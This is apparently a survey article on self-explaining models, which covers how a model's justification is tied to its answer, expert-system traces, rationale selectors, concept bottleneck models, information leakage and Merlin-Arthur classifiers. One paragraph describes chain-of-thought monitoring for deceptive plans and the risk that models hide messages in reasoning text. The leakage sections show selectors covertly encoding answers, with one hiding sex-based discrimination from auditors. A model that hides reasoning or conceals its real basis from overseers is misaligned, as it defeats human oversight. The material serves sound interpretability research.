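# Self-explaining models: tying justifications to answers, and whether an invalid justification predicts a wrong answer

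## What it means for a justification to be tied to an answer

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning system that returns a justification along with each answer. The justification may be a passage the model picked out as evidence, a list of features it detected in a scan, an explanation in ordinary language, a program or a formal proof. For language models, the justification is usually a chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace), which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Programs that explain themselves go back to the 1970s, and much of the work since then rests on the hope that the justification will help produce the answer. A reader who finds a mistake in the justification would then have reason to distrust the answer, even if they could not check the answer directly.

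Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both 6s. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid, because striking out both 2s in 12/24 would also give 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

Correctness depends only on the answer, so a pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes has a correct answer. A justification is valid when its steps are true of the problem and together support the answer. Striking out digits is invalid even when the result is correct. A justification is faithful when it reflects how the answer was produced, so the pupil's justification is faithful if the pupil really did get 1/4 by striking out the sixes. If the pupil had copied 1/4 from a neighbour and then written "divide top and bottom by 16", the justification would have been valid but unfaithful. Plausibility depends on the reader. The crossed-out sixes look enough like ordinary cancelling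 that a tired marker might accept them.

The same distinctions hold for models. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and valid when each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They note that a trace can be faithful and still wrong. They want validity checked mechanically wherever the domain allows it (redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, replaying an agent's tool calls). They treat a judge's rubric-based rating as weaker evidence. Such ratings are weaker because a judge who has no mechanical check can slide from rating validity to rating plausibility.

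An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful without any outward sign. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, describes neural networks that find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds it by scanning down to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. Elton's networks were brittle, which suggested to Elton that they used another method, perhaps looking for the bright object just above the kidneys. An explanation that mentioned ribs would have satisfied any radiologist but described nothing the network did. An explanation that matches the model's outputs can also be unfaithful, since many models with equal accuracy can differ greatly inside. Elton therefore distinguishes explanations that only reproduce a model's input-output behaviour from mechanistic ones, which approximately follow the transformations the model applies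 to its data.

### Routes from the question to the answer

In a graph of this dependence, one arrow runs from the question to the justification and another from the justification to the answer. If these are the only arrows, the question can affect the answer only through the justification. Most models also have an arrow straight from the question to the answer. This arrow represents the direct path, which is any route by which the question determines the answer without passing through the justification.

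Recall is the clearest case of an answer that doesn't depend on its justification. For one question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the model must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can retrieve "appeal to ignorance" from its training text without working anything out. It may then write a paragraph about evidence and the burden of proof, but a mistake in that paragraph would not affect the answer. The same can happen with familiar problems that seem to require reasoning. A model that has seen three school math problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may solve the next by completing a pattern.

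Common training methods do little to stop a model from reaching its answer without relying on its justification. Answer-only reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so a right answer gets the same reward whether the argument for it is good or bad. In some designs, such as when a model answers first and explains afterwards, an error in the justification can't affect the answer at all.

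One measure of how a model's justification is connected to its answer is causal importance, or how much the answer changes when an experimenter shortens or alters the justification. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Another measure is sufficiency, or whether a reader can recover the answer from the justification without seeing the question. A model can score high on both and still reason badly. Its answer may depend heavily on a false step, and a reader can recover the answer from a nonsensical justification if the justification ends by stating it.

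Leakage occurs when a justification carries information about the answer through something other than its stated meaning. For example, a model might open with "First" whenever the answer will be yes and "To begin" whenever it will be no. If the final answer depends on that opening, the text determines the answer, but a reader who checks the argument is not checking the part that determines it.

Coupling is the degree to which the validity of a justification and the correctness of its answer vary together because of how the model works. Hard questions tend to lead to both invalid justifications and wrong answers, so the two could be correlated even in a model whose justification had no influence on its answer. That correlation would still be useful to someone sorting a mix of easy and hard questions, but it would disappear among questions of equal difficulty. In a coupled model it would remain,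 because a mistake in the justification carries through to the answer.

### From an invalid argument to a wrong answer

An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, so logic alone does not let us infer from the invalidity that the conclusion is false. That inference is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. It goes from "if the argument is valid, its conclusion is true" and "the argument is not valid" to "its conclusion is false". Finding the flaw removes one reason to believe the answer but gives no reason to disbelieve it.

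Whether a justification is tied to an answer depends on where the answer came from. Suppose a bookkeeper hands in a total with a column of figures above it. The sheet looks the same whether the bookkeeper added up the column to get the total or copied the total from a bank statement and filled in the column afterwards. A wrong figure in the column almost certainly means a wrong total in the first case, but has no bearing on the total in the second.

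For a model the strength of this inference is a frequency. Let s be the probability that an answer is right given that its justification is invalid. The predictive value of invalidity, meaning the share of answers with invalid justifications that are wrong, is then 1 − s. On its own the number is hard to read, because some answers are wrong anyway. The comparison has to be with the base error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, and invalidity is a warning only when

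1 − s > b,

where b is the base error rate. An equivalent condition is sometimes easier to check. If a fraction v of justifications are invalid, and answers with valid justifications are wrong at rate w, then

b = v(1 − s) + (1 − v)w.

The base error rate b is an average of the two groups' error rates, so 1 − s exceeds b exactly when it exceeds w, that is, when answers with invalid justifications are wrong more often than answers with valid ones.

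Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong and 150 have invalid justifications. Whether an invalid justification predicts a wrong answer depends on how many of the 200 wrong answers are among the 150 with invalid justifications.

| | Invalidity linked to error | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invalid justification | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, wrong | 120 | 30 |
| Predictive value of invalidity | 80% | 20% |
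| Base error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate among the other 850 answers | 9.4% | 20% |
| Share of all errors caught | 60% | 15% |

In the left-hand column, a flawed justification raises the chance of error fourfold, and a user who discarded the answers with flawed justifications would remove 60% of the errors. In the right-hand column, a flawed justification doesn't predict error. The answers with flawed justifications make up 15% of all answers and contain 15% of the errors, the same share that 150 answers picked at random would contain on average. A user who looked only at the justifications would see 150 flawed ones in both cases.

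The graph helps to account for s. An answer with an invalid justification can be right because the direct path fixed it, or because the flawed justification happened to arrive at the right place. Let d be the share of invalid cases in which the direct path fixed the answer, a the accuracy of the direct path in those cases, and g the chance that a flawed justification which really did determine the answer still gave the right one. Then

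s = d·a + (1 − d)·g.

If the direct path always decides the answer (d = 1) and is right 80% of the time, the predictive value is 20%, as in the right-hand column. If the direct path is still right 80% of the time but flawed reasoning never reaches a right answer on its own (g = 0), the predictive value of 80% in the left-hand column means the direct path decides a quarter of the cases.

The value of g depends a good deal on the question. A flaw in a long calculation usually makes the final number wrong, though not always, as in the example of the pupil's sixes. On a yes-or-no question, even a flaw that makes the answer random leaves it right about half the time, so the predictive value stays near 50% even in a model with no direct path. Harmless flaws, such as a false aside that no later step uses, also raise g.

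Answers with invalid justifications could even be wrong less often than the model's answers overall. A model that wrote careless justifications for easy questions, where it already had the answer, and careful ones for hard questions would produce invalid justifications mostly for right answers. Ye and Durrett remarked in 2022 that bad explanations could make useful warnings, but whether they do should be measured for each model and each kind of task.

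### Soundness and completeness

So far we have assumed that we know which justifications are invalid. In practice, a person, a program or a second model has to identify them. This check can fail in two ways, which cause different problems.

A check is sound if no justification for a wrong answer passes it. Completeness means that every right answer comes with a justification that passes. If a check is sound, an answer that passes is right, but one that fails could be right or wrong. A check that rejected everything would be sound, for example, but its rejections wouldn't help identify wrong answers. Failing the check shows that an answer is wrong only if completeness holds, because then every right answer passes.

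Inferring a wrong answer from an invalid justification therefore requires completeness, which means that whenever the model's answer is right, the model must produce a good justification and the check must accept it. A good justification that exists but that the model doesn't produce is not enough. Mathematicians, for example, have published many broken proofs of true theorems, so a gap in a proof does not show that the theorem is false.

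In the left-hand column of the table, 80 wrong answers came with justifications that passed. True steps that jointly prove an answer guarantee that it is right, but outside mathematics and logic, justifications usually provide weaker support. For example, a lung nodule can have the spiky outline typical of cancer and be harmless. Some of the 80 justifications might likewise have given true evidence for a wrong answer, and in others the check might have missed a mistake. Both kinds are failures of soundness. The failures of completeness are the 30 right answers whose justifications did not pass, or 3.75% of the 800 right answers.

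That small percentage matters more as the model improves. Suppose the error rate falls to 20 wrong answers in 1,000, while the check still flags 60% of wrong answers and 3.75% of right ones. It now flags 12 wrong answers and about 37 right ones, so the predictive value drops from 80% to roughly 25%. This is still about twelve times the base error rate of 2%, a larger multiple than before. But a user who discarded every flagged answer would now throw away about three right answers for each wrong one.

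### From rule traces to chains of thought

The first self-explaining programs tied justifications to answers with almost no extra work. Expert systems of the 1970s drew conclusions by applying rules supplied by human specialists, and a record of the rules applied could serve as an explanation. The best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN responds that the information will help to classify the organism, lists what it has already established (for instance, that the organism is a gram-negative rod), and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence,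 with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. The command HOW traces a conclusion back to the rules behind it or to something the physician typed in earlier.

*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) describes these explanations as a by-product of the program's inference mechanism. In the graph's terms, MYCIN had no direct path, because the rules in the trace produced the conclusion. This made the trace useful for finding faults. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) says one purpose of the trace was to let a designer follow the deductive path and correct any invalid inferences.

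Users liked the traces less than designers did. Gilbert reports that the traces were long and repetitive, mixed internal bookkeeping with medicine, and gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. They also left out the reasons for the steps they listed, which a reader needs in order to judge validity. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English, and would explain that if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75. It could not explain why calcium matters, because the programmers had used that knowledge to write the code but left it out of the program, which could run without it. Swartout compares this to a cook who can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for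 baking powder. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose, and Swartout had to answer in person.

Southwick relays a similar case from MYCIN, a rule against giving tetracycline to children under seven. The trace shows that the program applied the rule, but it omits the fact that justifies the rule, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth. So even a perfectly faithful trace can leave its reader unable to tell whether it is valid.

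Programmers could have written the reasons in by hand, as stored text. Swartout objected that they can change the text and the code independently, so nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what the program does. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, instead used an automatic programmer to write the digitalis advisor from medical facts and general principles, and to record how each step came from them. The explanations could then draw on the reasons as well as the rules.

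Others doubted that an explanation should follow the program's reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, held that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, and that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. They proposed constructing it with a separate problem-solving process. Part of Wick's argument in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) is that human experts remember only some of what they did and rebuild the rest when asked, and that this freedom may be one reason their explanations are good. Moore and Paris (1991), by contrast, listed fidelity first in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They held that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust, so the explainer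 has to build its text from the same knowledge that solved the problem. Wick reports heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a primary task in its own right, and says that by 1993 most participants agreed it was.

Both sides had a point, but they wanted explanations for different purposes. Reconstruction may well give the user a better explanation to read, but the answer no longer depends on the justification, so a flaw in the explanation may come from the explaining process alone. Wick did see a way to restore a connection. If an expert system relied on rules it had learned from experience, trying to justify those rules might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed, and the system could then change its approach. A failed justification would count against the answer because the system acted on the failure.

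Neural networks brought the problem back in a harder form, since they have no rules to print. Elton, who traces the idea of self-explaining AI to Swartout, examined two networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not and also score visual attributes such as roundness and spikiness. Their designers presented the scores as explanations of the diagnosis, on the ground that the two outputs branch off from a shared trunk. Elton objected that nobody had shown the scores to be related to the diagnosis in any way. As a test, Elton proposed a relatedness score computed at the layer where the branches part:

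R(A_j) = Σ_i MI(L_i, D) · MI(L_i, A_j).

Here L_i is the activity of unit i in that layer, D is the diagnosis, A_j is the score for attribute j, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The sum is large when the same units are informative about both the diagnosis and the attribute.

This tie is weaker than it may appear. The score can be high when both outputs merely draw on the same units, and changing an attribute score after the branches split does not change the diagnosis. Elton's second suggestion, which is closer to the direct path, is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone. If it does worse than the original network, the network must be using information that the scores leave out. Elton also wanted a "warning light" that would come on when an input lay outside the range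 of the training data, which would work without anyone reading the explanation.

In 2022 Tamera Lanham, an alignment researcher, proposed having a language model think out loud and using its reasoning for oversight. Automated tools would scan the reasoning before the model acted and raise an alarm if it contained, for example, a plan to deceive. This works only if the written reasoning is causally responsible for the output, so the first item on Lanham's agenda was to test for that. The second was to build models that pass the tests. One idea was to use networks with fewer layers, which can do less unwritten computation and so have to rely more on the text. Another was to train the model against an adversary that tries to read the answer from its internal states while it is still reasoning, to discourage it from reaching the answer without the text. Lanham also warned that training a model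 to write reasoning that people approve of could push it to hide messages in the text, and thought the tests available at the time were far from foolproof, even in combination.

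## Classifiers that decide from selected evidence or named concepts

In the lung-nodule networks that Elton examined, the attribute scores and the diagnosis came from separate branches, so a mistake in the scores could not affect the diagnosis. The obvious remedy is to have one part of the model produce the justification and another part compute the answer from the justification alone. This is easiest in classifiers, where a justification can be as simple as a list of features such as "black wings" or a few words copied from a review.

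### Words selected from the text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, joined two networks. A selector reads the whole text and decides for each word whether to keep it. A predictor then gives an answer using only the kept words, which they call a rationale. They tried the design on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and other aspects. If a review mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the selector should keep that phrase and the predictor should use it to give a high rating for appearance.

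Nobody showed the selector which words to keep. It learned from a cost with three terms:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between keeping and dropping).

The first term encourages the model to keep enough words to predict the rating, the second keeps the selection short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

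Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews in which earlier researchers had marked which aspect each sentence described. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The corresponding figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. The selector kept between 7% and 14% of the text. A comparison network that gave every word a weight and selected those with the highest weights reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%, respectively.

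If the selector passes on a sentence about smell when the predictor is meant to rate appearance, the predictor can only rate the smell. That rating would often be right for appearance too, because beers that smell good tend to look good. In the full set of reviews, the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, and Lei and colleagues picked less correlated reviews for training to keep the model from mixing up the aspects. Where such correlations remain, evidence about the wrong aspect can easily lead to the right rating, which raises g, the chance that a flawed justification still gives a right answer.

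The rationale also doesn't show what the predictor does with the selected words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made this criticism in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* and proposed a design that shows this step as well.

### Concepts with weights

Their starting point is linear regression, which is easy to read because the prediction is a sum and each input adds a visible amount to it. They keep the sum but replace raw inputs with a small number of concepts, and let the weights depend on the input:

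f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h_i(x).

Here h_i(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in the input x, and θ_i(x) is the relevance of that concept for this input. Neural networks compute both. A classifier computes one such sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances. If the model wrongly detects a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and diagonal strokes count towards a 7, the score for 7 rises by exactly θ · h.

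This formula alone guarantees very little. Take a model with a single concept that always equals 1, and let its relevance θ(x) be the output of any neural network at all. The formula holds, but the explanation is empty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty to the training objective:

L_θ = ‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖.

The gradient ∇_x f(x) describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and J_h(x) describes how the concept scores change. If the relevances behave like fixed weights near x, the output can change only through the concepts, so the two terms in the penalty L_θ are equal. In the empty model the concept never changes, so J_h is zero and the penalty is as large as the gradient. The full objective is the ordinary classification loss plus λ · L_θ, plus a term that trains the concepts to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

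The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on the tasks tested. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting, and on some other datasets a moderate penalty raised accuracy. In one example, the model labelled a photograph of a deer as a ship, and the explanation listed the blue background as evidence against a deer. That explanation would rightly make a reader distrust the answer. But the model presumably also counted blue backgrounds in favour of ships in many photographs of real ships, where the same poor reason led to the right answer.

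The model learns the concepts itself, and a reader sees each one as the few training images that activate it most. Someone has to guess from those images that "Concept 3" means diagonal strokes. Until they do, the explanation is too vague to be false.

### Labels computed from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models use concepts that are named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used datasets in which people had labelled each image with concepts as well as an answer. One network, g, predicts the concepts from the image x, and another, f, predicts the answer from those concepts, so the output is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was a grade of arthritis severity. For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, and the answer was one of 200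 species.

Male scarlet tanagers and male summer tanagers are both red, but scarlet tanagers have black wings and summer tanagers have red ones. Imagine a classifier that scores the two species as follows:

scarlet = 2 · (red body) + 3 · (black wings)

summer = 2 · (red body) + 3 · (red wings).

It receives a photograph of a scarlet tanager in which glare makes the wings look red.

| | Red body | Black wings | Red wings | Scarlet score | Summer score | Answer |
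|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicts | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | Summer tanager (wrong) |
| After correction by hand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Scarlet tanager (right) |

A birdwatcher who can't name the species may still see that the wings are black, change the two numbers to match, and get the right answer from the model. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it is possible only because the model's answer depends on the concepts.

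The classifier could also use tail colour, with a weight of 3 for a black tail towards scarlet and 3 for a red tail towards summer. If it detects the black tail correctly, the scores before any correction are 5.3 for scarlet and 4.7 for summer, so the answer is right even though the wing colour is wrong. Adding concepts makes the classifier more robust to an error in any one of them, so a single false concept is a weaker sign that the answer is wrong.

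Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In the independent version, f is trained on the true concepts and receives predicted ones only after training. In the sequential version, g is trained first, and f is then trained on g's predictions. In the joint version, both are trained together on a weighted sum of the answer and concept errors. The standard model has the same architecture but is trained without the concept labels.

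| Training | X-ray grading error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. When the researchers read the bird attributes out of the standard model after training, they got 9.3% of them wrong, so training on the concepts improved how well the model represented them.

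They simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This is good evidence that wrong concepts were causing wrong grades. But arthritis grading is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade.

The joint bird model's average error rates don't show how often a wrong concept accompanied a wrong answer. The model got 3.1% of 112 attributes wrong, or about three and a half per photograph, and misidentified one bird in five. If all the attribute errors were on misidentified birds (about 17 each), any false attribute would mean that the answer was wrong. If the errors were spread evenly over the photographs, most correct identifications would also come with false attributes, and a reader who rejected every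 answer with a false attribute would reject nearly all of them.

Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by majority vote, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged. Because the species then determines the attribute labels, a network could do well on them by recognising the species and listing its usual attributes. In that case, the justification would come from the answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention results on birds are optimistic, partly because they assume that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

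Another of their experiments tested how much the models rely on the background of an image. For training, they pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and for testing they shuffled the pairing. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the bottleneck models between 48.2% and 49.6%. The background was a less useful shortcut for predicting attributes, because several species share each attribute and so it appeared on several backgrounds in training. The bottleneck models got only 7% of attributes wrong on average, so a low rate of concept errors can occur alongside a very high rate of wrong answers.

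### Leakage through concept scores

In the tanager example, the classifier received scores such as 0.9, where a person would say yes or no. Suppose a network always scores the wings of one species 0.91 for "black wings" and those of another 0.93. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the difference between them identifies the species, and a label predictor trained on these scores can learn to use it.

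*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition of this "task leakage". Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the correct answer. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information. In words, the model's version of the concept is more informative about the answer than the concept itself is. The paper separates this from inter-concept leakage, in which the representation of one concept carries extra information about another, for example when the wing-colour score also encodes the shape of the beak.

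One model in Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiments behaved as expected if its concept scores were subject to leakage. They trained this joint model with the weight on concept errors reduced from 1 to 0.01, so training focused almost entirely on predicting the grade. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its error rose slightly. Correct concepts should help if the scores represent only the concepts. If the scores also carry other information that the label predictor relies on, replacing them removes that information along with the mistakes. Koh and colleagues make the weaker claim that this model's concepts were poorly aligned with the true ones.

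Some of the joint bird model's advantage may come from a similar source. It misidentified 19.9% of birds, while the sequential model misidentified 24.3% with nearly the same attribute accuracy. Joint training adjusts the concept scores to reduce species errors, and the label predictor receives the raw scores, before the network squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. When Koh and colleagues passed on the squeezed scores instead, the error rose to 22.4%, though interventions worked better. They suspected that squeezing made the network harder to train. Losing leaked information would also raise the error, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

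The usual fix is to use hard concepts, rounding each score to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93, but a jointly trained network could still encode the species by getting certain attributes wrong in matching patterns, and 112 yes-or-no values leave plenty of room for that. Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning such a code because it is trained only on true concepts. In the X-ray experiments, the independent model had the lowest error of the three when all ten concepts were corrected, and a slightly higher error than the other two when none were.

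Both repairs reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the label predictor can no longer get the missing information in other ways. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel to restore the direct path from the image to the answer, but they point out that this channel may itself be using a concept that the user has just corrected.

### Leakage through the choice of words

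A selector produces no scores that could hide information, but its choice of words can. A selector for beer reviews could work out the rating itself and pass on the word "the" for a good beer and "a" for a bad one. The predictor would soon learn this code, and the rationale would be short and sufficient but useless as a justification. Lei and colleagues measured high precision, which makes such a crude code unlikely in their model, but that measure would not detect a code based on which words the selector picks within the right sentence.

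Yu and colleagues pointed out this possibility in 2019. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with photographs of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. If the selector always shows a patch of sea for boats and a patch of sky for islands, the predictor can be right every time, even though the patches contain no evidence of a boat or an island.

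They also produced such a code in an experiment. Using census records with twelve fields per person, they trained a classifier to accept only men, with a selector that could show it only one field from each record. When they penalised the selector for choosing "sex", it switched to sending "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and the classifier continued to discriminate by sex. To an auditor reading the justifications, the decisions would have appeared to be based on schooling and working hours.

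Their repair, which builds on earlier work by Chang and colleagues, adds a second, hostile selector. The cooperative selector, Merlin, picks a piece of the input that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the right class. The hostile selector, Morgana, picks a piece of the same input that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the piece, and may answer "don't know". The names come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory.

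In the boat example, Morgana can send Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Training penalises such errors, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin's code then stops working, and Merlin does better by sending part of a hull or a beach, which Morgana cannot find in a photograph of the other class.

The census experiment followed this pattern. With Morgana in the training, the system could no longer base its decisions on sex while hiding that it did so. Under the same penalty for revealing sex, Merlin went back to sending the "sex" field. When the researchers raised the penalty further, Merlin hid the field again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

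### What the Merlin-Arthur guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns how informative Merlin's selections are, which Wäldchen and colleagues measure by precision. If Merlin selects a piece of a random example, precision is the probability that another random example containing that piece belongs to the same class as the first. For two equally common classes, a patch of sky that appears in both equally often has a precision of 0.5.

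Completeness and soundness become matters of degree here. Let ε_c be the largest share of either class on which Arthur fails to give the right answer from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the largest share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Both are measurable on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B).

B is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. The other two quantities, α and κ, describe how the guarantee can weaken. Morgana's relative success rate, α, compares how often Morgana finds a piece that works with how often Merlin does, when one exists. If Morgana searches poorly, Arthur may look sound only because she missed his weakness.

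The quantity κ, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, is less intuitive. Their example has two classes of seven pictures. The first class has six pictures of a single fish each and one picture of six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures of a single piece of fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help tell the classes apart. Merlin can still send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Morgana can use this to mislead Arthur only in the two pictures with six objects. Arthur therefore does well on 12 of the 14 pictures, even though no individual fish or fruit indicates the class. In this dataset κ is 6.

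Suppose the classes are equal in size and both error rates are 5%. If κ and α are both 1, precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 10, or if Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, the bound falls to about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

For small tables of data, a program can check every possible selection, so Morgana's search is perfect. A table with 14 fields has only 3,432 different sets of seven. Images have too many possible selections to check, so Wäldchen and colleagues have to assume that κ and α stay moderate, which they say they cannot currently confirm for κ. On handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound they computed under that assumption, though the bound became very loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) adapts the game to select concepts instead of pixels and notes the same weakness,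 that Merlin can use uninformative features and still score well on both measures when κ is large.

Evidence can also have high precision without being a good reason for the answer. In the original census data, marital status and relationship are strongly correlated with sex, so when the researchers left those fields in, Merlin could use them to convey sex without any code. The bound limits how often Merlin relies on uninformative evidence, but Arthur may still be right when he labels a photograph an island because of a patch of sky.

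### Language models with a concept layer

Concept bottlenecks need labelled concepts, which are scarce for text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) generated them automatically. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, and used a separate model to score how similar each text was to each concept. They then trained a language model to reproduce these scores in a layer of named units, and a weighted sum of those units gives the class.

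Without a correction step, this approach was one to five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model. Adding the step removed most of the difference.

| Dataset | Concept model | With corrected concept scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
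| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction uses the true class of each training text. If a concept came from ChatGPT's list for a different class, its score becomes zero, even if the text contains it. For example, a favourable film review might complain about a dull script. If "dull script" is on the list for negative reviews, the training target marks the concept as absent. Sun and colleagues regard this as removing errors in the automatic scores, and it surely removes many. But it also makes the concept targets depend on the answer, which is close to the definition of task leakage. Such training rewards a model for guessing the class first and then activating the concepts that belong to it. False concepts might then accompany wrong answers quite reliably, because both follow from the same wrong guess.

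Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness by asking people whether the texts that most activated a unit matched its name, and which of two models gave the better explanation. Their model's average rating was about 1.5 times that of earlier methods. The first question bears on whether the names are accurate, but the second mostly tests plausibility. Neither would reveal whether a unit also encoded the class label. *Concept Layers* (2025) raises the more practical objection that these models remain specific to one task and depend on an outside language model for their concepts.

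A larger attempt, covering general text, is *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. In the technical report that followed in August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 named concepts, from broad themes such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

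No list of names covers everything a language model needs, so the layer splits the model's internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The part k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next token is also a sum of three contributions, one from each part. These contributions would add up exactly for any choice of k and u, because ε makes up the difference. How much the concepts contribute to the score therefore depends on the training, which rewards a small ε and randomly drops it so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

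On average, k and u together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions, and ε accounts for the other 12.4%. The named concepts make up some part of the 87.6%, so that figure is an upper limit on the share a reader can interpret by name. Even a small ε can change which word is chosen when the scores are close. If the concepts give one word 9.0 and another 8.8, and ε adds 0.8 to the first and 1.2 to the second, the second word is chosen by 10.0 to 9.8, even though the concepts supplied about 90% of both totals. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε in smaller models and found the loss of capability too large to accept.

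To limit leakage, they replaced the predicted named concepts with the correct ones during training, always at first and about half the time later on. As in Koh and colleagues' independent training, the rest of the model cannot learn to depend on a code hidden in the predictions, because the predictions are so often replaced. They also penalised linear statistical dependence between k and u, so that the named and unnamed parts would carry different information.

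The results on this dependence were mixed. The measure, for which zero is ideal, stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the last third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to hiding too much of the training text and supplying correct concepts less often. The final model's value was 1.55, better than the 2.16 they had predicted from smaller models using total computation alone. It was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which treated model size and amount of data separately and had fitted the smaller models more closely.

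Low dependence between the two parts would not rule out leakage inside a named concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The accounting would then give the correct contribution of the "sports" variable to a word, and changing the variable would have the predicted effect, but the label would describe the variable incompletely. In their closest test of the labels, another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promotes match its name. The average was 3.77, which suggests that most labels are roughly right, but such a rating could easily miss a hidden second meaning.

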